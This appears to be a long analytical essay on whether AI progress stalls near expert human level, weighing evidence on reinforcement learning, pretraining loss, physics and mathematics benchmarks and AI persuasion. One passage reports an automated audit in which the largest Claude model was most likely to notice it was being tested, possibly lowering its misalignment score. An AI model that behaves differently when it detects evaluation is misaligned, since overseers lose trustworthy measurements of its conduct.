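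These data are a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as a measure of what a model can do in everyday work. They are weaker evidence of a plateau near expert level, because a 12-minute horizon is far below that level. The 80% threshold is also demanding for real requests. If more than a fifth of them are impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil, no system can reach 80% at any task length.

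Broader measures agree with METR's trend, though the evidence has gaps. METR also examined progress inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no strong diminishing returns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly. Epoch AI found progress speeding up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another measure, where models have no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

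### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 calculations that were related to current physics research but had no published answers. Physicists contributed the calculations, often by taking a problem from one of their recent papers and changing it enough that the old answer wouldn't help solve the new one.

One problem asks for the Page time of a black-hole model, which is roughly when the escaping radiation starts to give back information. An agent has to find the right earlier paper, rework its equations from five dimensions to four, and solve them numerically while avoiding errors at the points where they become infinite. A physicist who co-wrote that paper took about a day to solve the problem. The team estimates that only a few other experts could have solved it before modern agents, and would have needed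 several days.

The agents had to answer in a form that was hard to guess, usually a number. Each agent tried the set once with web search and once without. The costs below are for the runs with web search, divided by the number of correct answers.

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $5.23 |
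| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $14.84 at list prices |

No model solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several other problems, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers turned out to be right. The team had less reason to recheck a problem when the model and the expert agreed, so shared errors could have gone unnoticed.

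Expert level here means the work of the specialists who contributed the problems, each in their own field and with as much time as they liked. No physicist was tested on the whole set, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that anyone could attempt more than a fraction of it. They conclude that the best agents match world experts at concrete calculations, even in specialised areas. They also say that the problems extend existing results using known techniques, and that AI agents have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

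A score of 49 out of 50 shows that a model has reached expert level at these calculations, but not how fast it was improving when it got there. Later models can beat that score by only one point, but their cost per correct answer could still show a trend if someone repeats the test with them. A correct answer already costs $2.37, far less than a day of a physicist's time.

Models have more room to improve on other physics tests. In *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the best of five models fully solved 68% of 63 problems based on published derivations, and 74% of 43 problems that changed the theoretical conditions. Part of the difference from TheoPhysEval probably comes from the marking. TheoPhysEval counts only the final answer, whereas PHYRD has detailed marking guides for each part of a problem, and the models' solutions had missing arguments as well as conceptual errors.

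### The Riemann hypothesis and other open problems

AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in the second half of 2026. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when certain systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. In September OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, which settled one of the Millennium Prize problems. Chandra and colleagues also list the "dying percolation conjecture", which says that a random network on a grid has no infinite connected cluster at the exact density where one is about to form.

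The Riemann hypothesis was better known than any of these. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2, so that they lie on a single line. Their positions govern how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263. The hypothesis guarantees that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

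In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than before.

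About three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no accompanying paper. Alpöge released the proof as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and it also proved the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

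Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof's length supports this account. It is 17 million lines long, which would take a person 93 years to write at 500 lines a day.

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms or from results it has already checked. The code might still prove a slightly different statement, rely on an extra assumption or exploit a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, explains how volunteers ruled out these problems. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved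 exactly that statement.

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted it. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false result if standard set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. He found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. A shortened proof of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November and also passed his checks.

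Human understanding has lagged behind the verification. Rubinstein's draft guide, already 265 pages long on 22 November, derived the hypothesis from one central inequality. It reduced that inequality to thirteen statements but didn't yet prove them in ordinary mathematical language.

Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so this result is beyond what any of them had managed alone. An expert chose the direction, so the result doesn't show what Claude could have done without one. It is also weak evidence about the speed of progress, because nobody has published how many attempts on famous problems failed. But a failure in August followed by a proof in November would be surprising if models had stalled at expert level.

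### Which ceiling these results count against

All of these systems are hybrids, and in most of the tasks a program could check the answer. One such program, Lean, is about as rigorous an evaluator as anyone could build. The results therefore count against a broad ceiling, the idea that any system starting from human text will stall near expert level whatever training follows. They provide little evidence about the strict ceiling, which concerns models that have no way to evaluate their output.

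The evidence also doesn't rule out the practical ceiling, which predicts that human data will give diminishing returns and that RL will go further. Experiments that vary the training are needed to tell how much of the recent progress came from RL. Results are also weaker on tasks that a program can't check. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

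### Base models on their own

To test the strict and practical ceilings, researchers would need a series of base models, each pretrained with more computing power than the last, and a scoring scale that continues past expert level. Because base models are bad at following instructions, researchers could give every model the same worked examples in its prompt, then compare the results with those of experts on the same tasks. The training text would also have to exclude reasoning written by models that had already been through RL.

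The existing measurements of base models don't show whether progress slows near expert human level. The oldest models on METR's chart, such as GPT-2 from 2019, had only pretraining, and their horizons were a few seconds. Developers of open models publish scores for their base models, mostly on tests with a maximum score. Pretraining loss has no expert human score to compare against, although Buck Shlegeris and colleagues came close to providing one in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). They had people guess the next token of ordinary text, and even a fairly small version of GPT-3 did better. Human level was clearly no barrier at the task that base models train on. But people rarely practise guessing tokens, and both sides can accept that models are better at it.

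### The score on test 2

Someone who believed in the broad ceiling might have given a 15% chance that hybrids would pass experts at checkable tasks by late 2026 without slowing down, while someone who believed the foundation claim might have given it 75%. The evidence therefore favours the foundation claim over the broad ceiling by a ratio of 5, at least where programs can check the answers. The software, physics and mathematics results aren't independent enough to multiply this ratio, because they come from a few companies' closely related models.

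Sutton's succession claim is harder to test because he expects hybrids to slow down eventually but gives no date, and because he had set mathematics apart before the 2026 proofs. If the same results had a 50% chance under succession, the ratio would be 1.5, and the evidence would **favour neither** foundation nor succession. Evidence on whether pretraining alone slows near expert level would separate the strict and practical ceilings from the no-cap claim, but this is **not yet testable** with published measurements.

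## How much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning?

Hybrid systems, which are built with both pretraining and RL, have passed skilled professionals on many checkable tasks, and their progress has not slowed. If RL supplied nearly all the recent improvement, pretraining could have stalled, as the practical ceiling predicts, without outsiders noticing. If RL mainly brought out abilities that base models already had, further progress would still depend on better pretraining. RL's share of the improvement depends on how one counts it, so measuring that share may not settle the question.

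### Why RL has no fixed share

Suppose a developer has a weak base model and a strong one, and tests each with and without RL. The scores are invented.

| | No RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Weak base | 10 | 20 |
| Strong base | 30 | 80 |

Going from the weakest system to the strongest adds 70 points. If the developer improves the base model first, pretraining adds 20 points and RL then adds 50. If the developer applies RL first, RL adds 10 points and the better base model then adds 60. Averaging the two orders gives pretraining 40 points and RL 30. Economists call this average the Shapley value, and it is a fair way to divide a total, but it hides the most important fact in the table, that 40 of the 70 points appear only when a system has both improvements. Made separately, they add 20 and 10 points.

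Spending on RL doesn't show who is right either. People who think human data is running out expect developers to move computing power to RL, and so do people who think pretraining has built a good foundation for it. Test 3 is therefore whether RL's gains depend on the base model. In the table they do, since the same RL adds 50 points on one base model and 10 on the other.

### Why a better base model helps RL

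A model trained with only a pass-or-fail reward learns nothing from a problem until it first solves it. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 10 attempts at 10% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

The reward also carries little information. The average information in a yes-or-no result is its entropy, measured in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

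A pass-or-fail result carries the most information on average, 1 bit, when the model's chance of success, p, is 0.5. At p = 0.001 the average is only about 0.011 bits, because nearly every attempt fails, as expected. It also falls towards zero as p approaches 1. RL therefore learns fastest from problems that the model can sometimes solve, and at the start of training, the quality of the base model determines which problems those are.

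Pretraining gets information from every token. If it gets about 1 bit per token, 10,000 tokens of text provide about 10,000 bits. In reinforcement learning (RL), an attempt at a hard problem can also run to 10,000 tokens, but it produces a single reward, which carries at most 1 bit, or about 0.011 bits if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. By this rough count, RL gets between 10,000 and 900,000 times less information from the same amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, October 2025) that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

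But some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in web text concerns names, dates and wording, while a reward for a correct proof is directly relevant to the ability to write proofs. Ord's estimate is a good reason to think RL is an inefficient way to learn facts, but it is weaker evidence about how much RL can improve a model's use of facts and methods it already has.

### Sharpening what the base model can do

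Some researchers think reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce good answers it could already produce, and doesn't enable new ones. If they are right, no amount of this training would take a hybrid system far beyond its base model, even in mathematics.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt, while a version tuned with RL always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With 10 attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 18% of them. It would match the tuned model's 80% with about 80 attempts and reach 99% with 256, while the tuned model would stay at 80%.

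*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found curves that cross in this way. The team compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family, with versions that other groups had tuned by RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On six sets of mathematics problems, the tuned models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its tuned version at k = 128. The team saw the same pattern in programming and in questions about images.

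A model is more likely to reach the right number by bad reasoning when it gets many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the tuned model had one for 23 of its 25. Programming results are even harder to get by luck, because the code must pass every test.

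The team also found that the base models gave fairly high probabilities to the tuned models' solutions, which suggests that the solutions didn't originate in RL. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, did widen the range of problems the small model could solve. Distillation uses next-token prediction, so here imitation added abilities that RL didn't, although the stronger model may have got them from RL.

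*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) gives another reason to think that some gains from RL draw on abilities the base model already had. Training one Qwen mathematics model with random rewards raised its score on a set of competition problems by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out habits the model already had. Random rewards largely failed to help other families of models. Much of the evidence on both sides of the dispute comes from Qwen, so it may not hold for other models.

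The base models' success at large k is also less useful in practice than it sounds, because someone has to find the one correct answer among 256. A proof checker makes this easy, but a user who takes the first answer from the base model in the example will be right 2% of the time.

### Evidence that RL adds something

Replies to Yue's group came within months. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By that standard, a tuned 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on recent competition problems even with 1,024 attempts per problem. This suggests that lucky guesses had helped the base models more than the hand checks showed, though the result depends on another model's judgement of the reasoning.

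*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, attributed the small gains to short training runs. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The improvement was greatest where the starting model had been weakest, but on some mathematics tests pass@k stopped growing or shrank, as in the earlier study. The starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, so it wasn't a plain base model.

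In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. They invented functions that edit strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. They then used RL on problems that combined two functions. The model could then combine three or more, which it had never practised. Training on correct written solutions to the same two-function problems didn't have this effect, and neither did RL on single functions. The ability to combine functions was new, but the model had learned the individual functions from examples.

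*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how improving existing skills can let a model solve problems it couldn't before. A long solution works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose a problem needs 30 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. The chance of a complete solution is about one in a billion, and the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (pass@256) is nearly 0. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, a single attempt at the long problem succeeds about 4% of the time, and pass@256 rises to nearly 100%. RL has then made the long problem solvable just by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

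*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps explain why pass@k so often falls. It followed individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable. But as training continued, the model stopped solving a growing number of problems it used to solve, so the total number solved hid the gains.

Part of those gains could be luck. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row, so a rerun of the base model would also solve some of the "unsolvable" problems. The paper's second experiment is more convincing. Training only on the hardest group of problems, labelled as solved in none of eight attempts, raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's.

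*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems the base model rarely solves. A small group of attempts at such a problem usually contains no correct solution, so training can settle on a common wrong approach before sampling the right one. The paper proposes a way to protect the rare correct solutions, but doesn't claim that this method finds solutions the base model lacked.

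The sharpening view still has support. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the activity patterns inside models that accompany arithmetic mistakes. RL changed which outputs the models favoured but left those patterns largely unchanged. The result covers one narrow kind of reasoning, and a model could learn to plan long proofs better without changing how it represents arithmetic mistakes.

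These experiments suggest that the early RL runs mostly sharpened what the base model could already do, and that longer or better-aimed training can produce solutions that the base model practically never would. These new solutions combine steps that the base model could already take at least occasionally. For test 3, the two camps disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that the base model limits what RL has to work with.

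### The same RL on different base models

A more direct test gives different base models the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) reports such a test on two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After identical RL, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

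Before any RL, Qwen already tended to check its work and back up when an approach failed, and Llama mostly didn't. Training Llama on a few examples of this behaviour first allowed RL to bring it level with Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. So the difference between the base models mattered a great deal, but it took little training to fix. More pretraining on mathematical text chosen for the same habits also worked.

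DeepSeek provided a larger comparison in January 2025 with R1-Zero. The company skipped supervised demonstrations and applied RL directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The reward checked only answers and formatting. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the model's score with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. It also began to write much longer solutions and re-examine its own steps, without being shown how during RL. It may have seen examples during pretraining, since DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages it used included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

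The company then applied large-scale RL to a smaller base model, Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model. It scored 47%, 24 points below the stronger base model after similar RL. The two base models differ in size, data and design, so we can't tell from the gap which of these mattered. The same Qwen base model did better through imitation, scoring 72.6% after fine-tuning on solutions written by DeepSeek's finished R1 model.

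Neither experiment reveals whether the head start would disappear with much more RL, which is what the succession claim predicts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The team used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and found that performance R follows an S-shaped curve as the RL computing C grows:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

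Here R₀ is the score before RL, A is the score at which the curve flattens, C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30, its curve flattens at 60, C_mid is 10,000 hours and B is 1. It scores 45 after 10,000 hours and about 57 after 100,000. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would add fewer than 3 points.

Many changes to the training recipe only altered how quickly a model approached A, though some raised A itself. A larger model with 16 sets of expert parameters also had a higher A than one with 8 billion parameters, and it passed the smaller model's final score with about a sixth of the RL compute. If the fitted curves hold beyond the range the team measured, more RL of the same kind would never close the gap between the two models, though a new kind of RL might.

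In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. RL raised pass@128 only when its problems were somewhat harder than those in pretraining but the model could still occasionally solve them. RL could extend a skill to stories with a different setting if about 1% of the pretraining text had used that setting, but not if the setting was absent or nearly absent. With total compute held fixed, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone on the hardest problems.

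Anthropic has released one comparison among leading models, though it concerns behaviour more than ability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's disclosures, four Claude models of increasing size went through post-training together. In an automated audit, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This fits the idea that stronger base models gain more from the same post-training. But the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could have lowered its score.

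### GPT-4.5, o3 and the missing combination

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was mainly a scale-up of pretraining. Oxford AIGI says pretraining compute rose about tenfold, and notes that OpenAI quietly retired the model. Many people took GPT-4.5's modest reception as a sign that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Meanwhile, OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, improved quickly through reinforcement learning.

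Both routes became measurable in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). His counterpart at Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That paper published Anthropic's losses and presented OpenAI's alongside scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. 机器之心 reports the figures.

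| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own projects that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these are the usual next-token losses. The drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 therefore means that the typical probability given to the true token rose by about 3%.

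GPT-4o and o3 are nearly the same at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of this gap to reinforcement learning. The larger pretraining run behind GPT-4.5 added 10 points over GPT-4o. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

These are three of the four numbers in a table like the invented one at the start. GPT-4o stands for a weaker base with little RL, GPT-4.5 for a stronger base with little RL, and o3 for the weaker base with a lot of RL. The missing number is the score GPT-4.5's base model would get after o3's RL, but OpenAI never released such a model. If the gains from the better base and from RL simply added up, the score would be 159. A score well above that would show that a better base model makes RL more valuable,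 and a score near 149 would show that a better base model adds almost nothing after RL.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5 but, unlike GPT-4.5, had heavy RL. But OpenAI also improved its RL between o3 and GPT-5.5, so we can't simply treat GPT-5.5 as GPT-4.5 with o3's RL.

o3 also uses far more computing on each answer than GPT-4o does. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord tried to separate the effect of RL from the effect of longer reasoning by plotting scores against reasoning length. A reasoning model's scores rise along a steady line as it writes more, and the base model's score is slightly below that line. The small vertical gap is the gain from RL at a fixed length, and the rise along the line is the gain from longer reasoning. In an example in *How well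 does RL scale*, the reasoning was about 30 times longer, and the extra length contributed much more than RL did at a fixed length.

Ord concludes that early RL mattered mostly because it let models make good use of longer reasoning. That seems right, but it gives RL more credit than the title of his essay suggests. A base model gains little from producing 30 times as much text, so the extra length is worthwhile only after RL, and the gain again comes from the two combined.

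The timing of progress suggests that RL contributed but doesn't show how much. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to RL. The match is loose, because April was about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Epoch AI also notes that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more computing at the time of use all arrived within a few months of each other.

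*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) points out that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, about two, only in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale RL later, though others attribute its acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. If RL caused both accelerations, it gave each company a lasting increase in the pace of progress rather than a single jump, which we wouldn't expect if RL only sharpened a fixed base model.

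### What RL costs

Early RL runs added little to the cost of training. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimates that RL raised the total cost of training the first reasoning models by only about 1%. DeepSeek later disclosed that R1-Zero's RL took 101,000 GPU-hours, about 4% of the 2.66 million used to pretrain the base model. In December 2025, the company put the cost of post-training its V3.2 model at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a programming tool, increased its RL 20-fold on the same base model for Composer 1.5, and used more compute on RL than had gone into pretraining that base model.

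Ord argued in 2025 that progress from adding computing power would slow down, because further growth in RL would be expensive and the growth of pretraining had stalled. He infers from charts OpenAI published for o1 that RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in computing power as longer reasoning does for the same gain. When RL was 1% of the cost of training, a tenfold increase added only 9% to the total. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the whole training run more than five times as expensive.

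His arithmetic is sound, and the S-shaped curves that Khatri's team found support the same conclusion. But his calculation assumes that developers keep using the same RL on the same base models. Progress in 2026 was faster than he expected, partly because base models improved.

### Pretraining speeds up again

Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's losses that the company's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. If he is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from GPT-4.5, came from post-training and longer reasoning. Silver and Sutton similarly wrote in April 2025 that progress from supervised learning alone was slowing.

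In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. Anthropic's losses, which are measured on different data and a different scale, also fell faster in 2026, from 0.250 in April to 0.225 for its best internal model in November.

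The size of OpenAI's drop is in doubt. Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of data. Critics also note that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) reports much the same results with code, web pages and other material, so the choice of text seems to matter little, at least for open models.

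If the drop is real, it may have an ordinary cause. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. In that case, the flat stretch resulted from an engineering failure at one company and was not evidence of a limit of human text. Anyone defending the practical ceiling would have to explain the fast improvement in some other way, for instance by showing that most of the new training data came from models that had already been through RL.

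Better data probably played a large part. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of each year's model design and each year's text collection from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They used public collections and at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model, millions of times fewer than leading models use. Their result doesn't show how much of the improvement in data came from better selection of human writing and how much from machine-written text.

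Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations would need about 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. Algorithmic progress includes improvements to both pretraining and RL, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. But such progress does make a company's spending on each kind of training a poor guide to its contribution. Final training runs also account for only a minority of research computing at all three companies examined in Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute*.

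Ivanov has made the most direct attempt to measure how much of recent progress came from better text prediction and how much came from other sources. He measured the text-prediction loss of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted the index score as a linear function of that loss and the release date. Among models whose base models had equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their improvement (95% interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than better text prediction.

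That something includes better fine-tuning, distillation and longer reasoning as well as RL. The formula also assumes that an improvement in post-training adds the same number of points to every base model, so it can't detect the kind of interaction that test 3 is about.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the same fall in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in ability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and ability rose by 10 points on the index. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have brought a gain of about 50 points, but the gain was 27, even with further RL. 机器之心 reports that METR also found that ability did not improve faster to match the faster fall in loss. This may be partly because points on the index become harder to gain, or because better prediction of OpenAI's code was less related to the skills the index measures.

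Researchers at the companies draw different lessons. Pachocki thinks other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he treats that forecast as a lower bound on what the finished model can do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards smaller base models with more RL. That warning makes sense only if RL can replace some pretraining. Both could be right, because RL may be able to make up for a somewhat weaker base model but still need a good one.

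### The score on test 3

If the sufficiency claim is true, RL should add little that more pretraining would not. Someone who held that claim might have given a 20% chance that RL and the longer reasoning it made possible would raise GPT-4o's score by 22 points while a tenfold larger pretraining run raised it by 10. Someone who held the foundation claim might have given 80%. The evidence therefore **favours foundation over sufficiency** by a ratio of 4 to 1. It doesn't rule out that pretraining with much more compute could have produced the same gain.

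The evidence **favours neither** foundation nor succession. Better base models gained more from RL in the experiments with Countdown, R1-Zero and invented word problems, and in the runs by Khatri's team. A believer in foundation might have given this pattern a probability of 0.9, and a believer in succession 0.6, because on the succession view the head start from a better base model should shrink only when RL becomes much larger than it was in these experiments. The ratio of 1.5 is too small to favour either claim. It is **not yet testable** with published results whether the head start survives when RL uses many times more computing than pretraining, since nobody has reported running several base models that far.

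## Performance above experts where nothing checks the answer

Nearly all the experiments on RL in mathematics and code relied on a program that could check whether an answer was right. No such program exists for writing a good eulogy or picking a promising research project. If human text and ratings hold models near human level, the limit should be clearest on tasks like these. Thore Graepel challenged a critic on whether language models are reliable in fields where nobody can verify the answers, and 机器之心 reports that the critic conceded they aren't yet, but blamed current RL methods.

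### Five grades of checking

| Grade | Example | What decides who did better | Could a result show skill above every expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | A proof in Lean | A program that accepts only valid steps | Yes |
| Answer key | A hospital case with a published diagnosis | The key | Only above the people who took the test, because experts wrote the key |
| Later outcome | A charity appeal, an election forecast | What happens next | Yes |
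| Expert judgement | A short story, a research proposal | The graders' preferences | Only as far as the graders can recognise it |
| Nothing agreed | A country's foreign policy for the next fifty years | Nobody can say yet | No |

Many tasks fall between two rows. A program can pass all its tests and still be a mess for the next programmer to maintain.

If there is a practical ceiling, models' lead over experts should shrink as checking gets weaker. RL with a formal checker can reward an answer that no person would have thought of, but when the reward depends on experts' judgement, models should settle at about the level those experts can appreciate. If there is no cap, the strength of checking shouldn't matter much, because better prediction lowers the loss in every subject. If the foundation claim is right, models should be furthest ahead where RL had a verifier, but some habits they learned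 there, such as looking for evidence against a first guess, should carry over to other work.

Test 4 works best when the model had no verifier for the task in training but its results in the test can be checked reliably. For example, researchers can count how much money a chatbot raises for charity even if its developer never rewarded it for raising money. Outsiders can only partly confirm that a model had no verifier for a task in training, since companies don't publish lists of what they reward.

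### Persuading strangers

Persuasion comes close to meeting both conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change after a chat with ChatGPT about a non-political subject.

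| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
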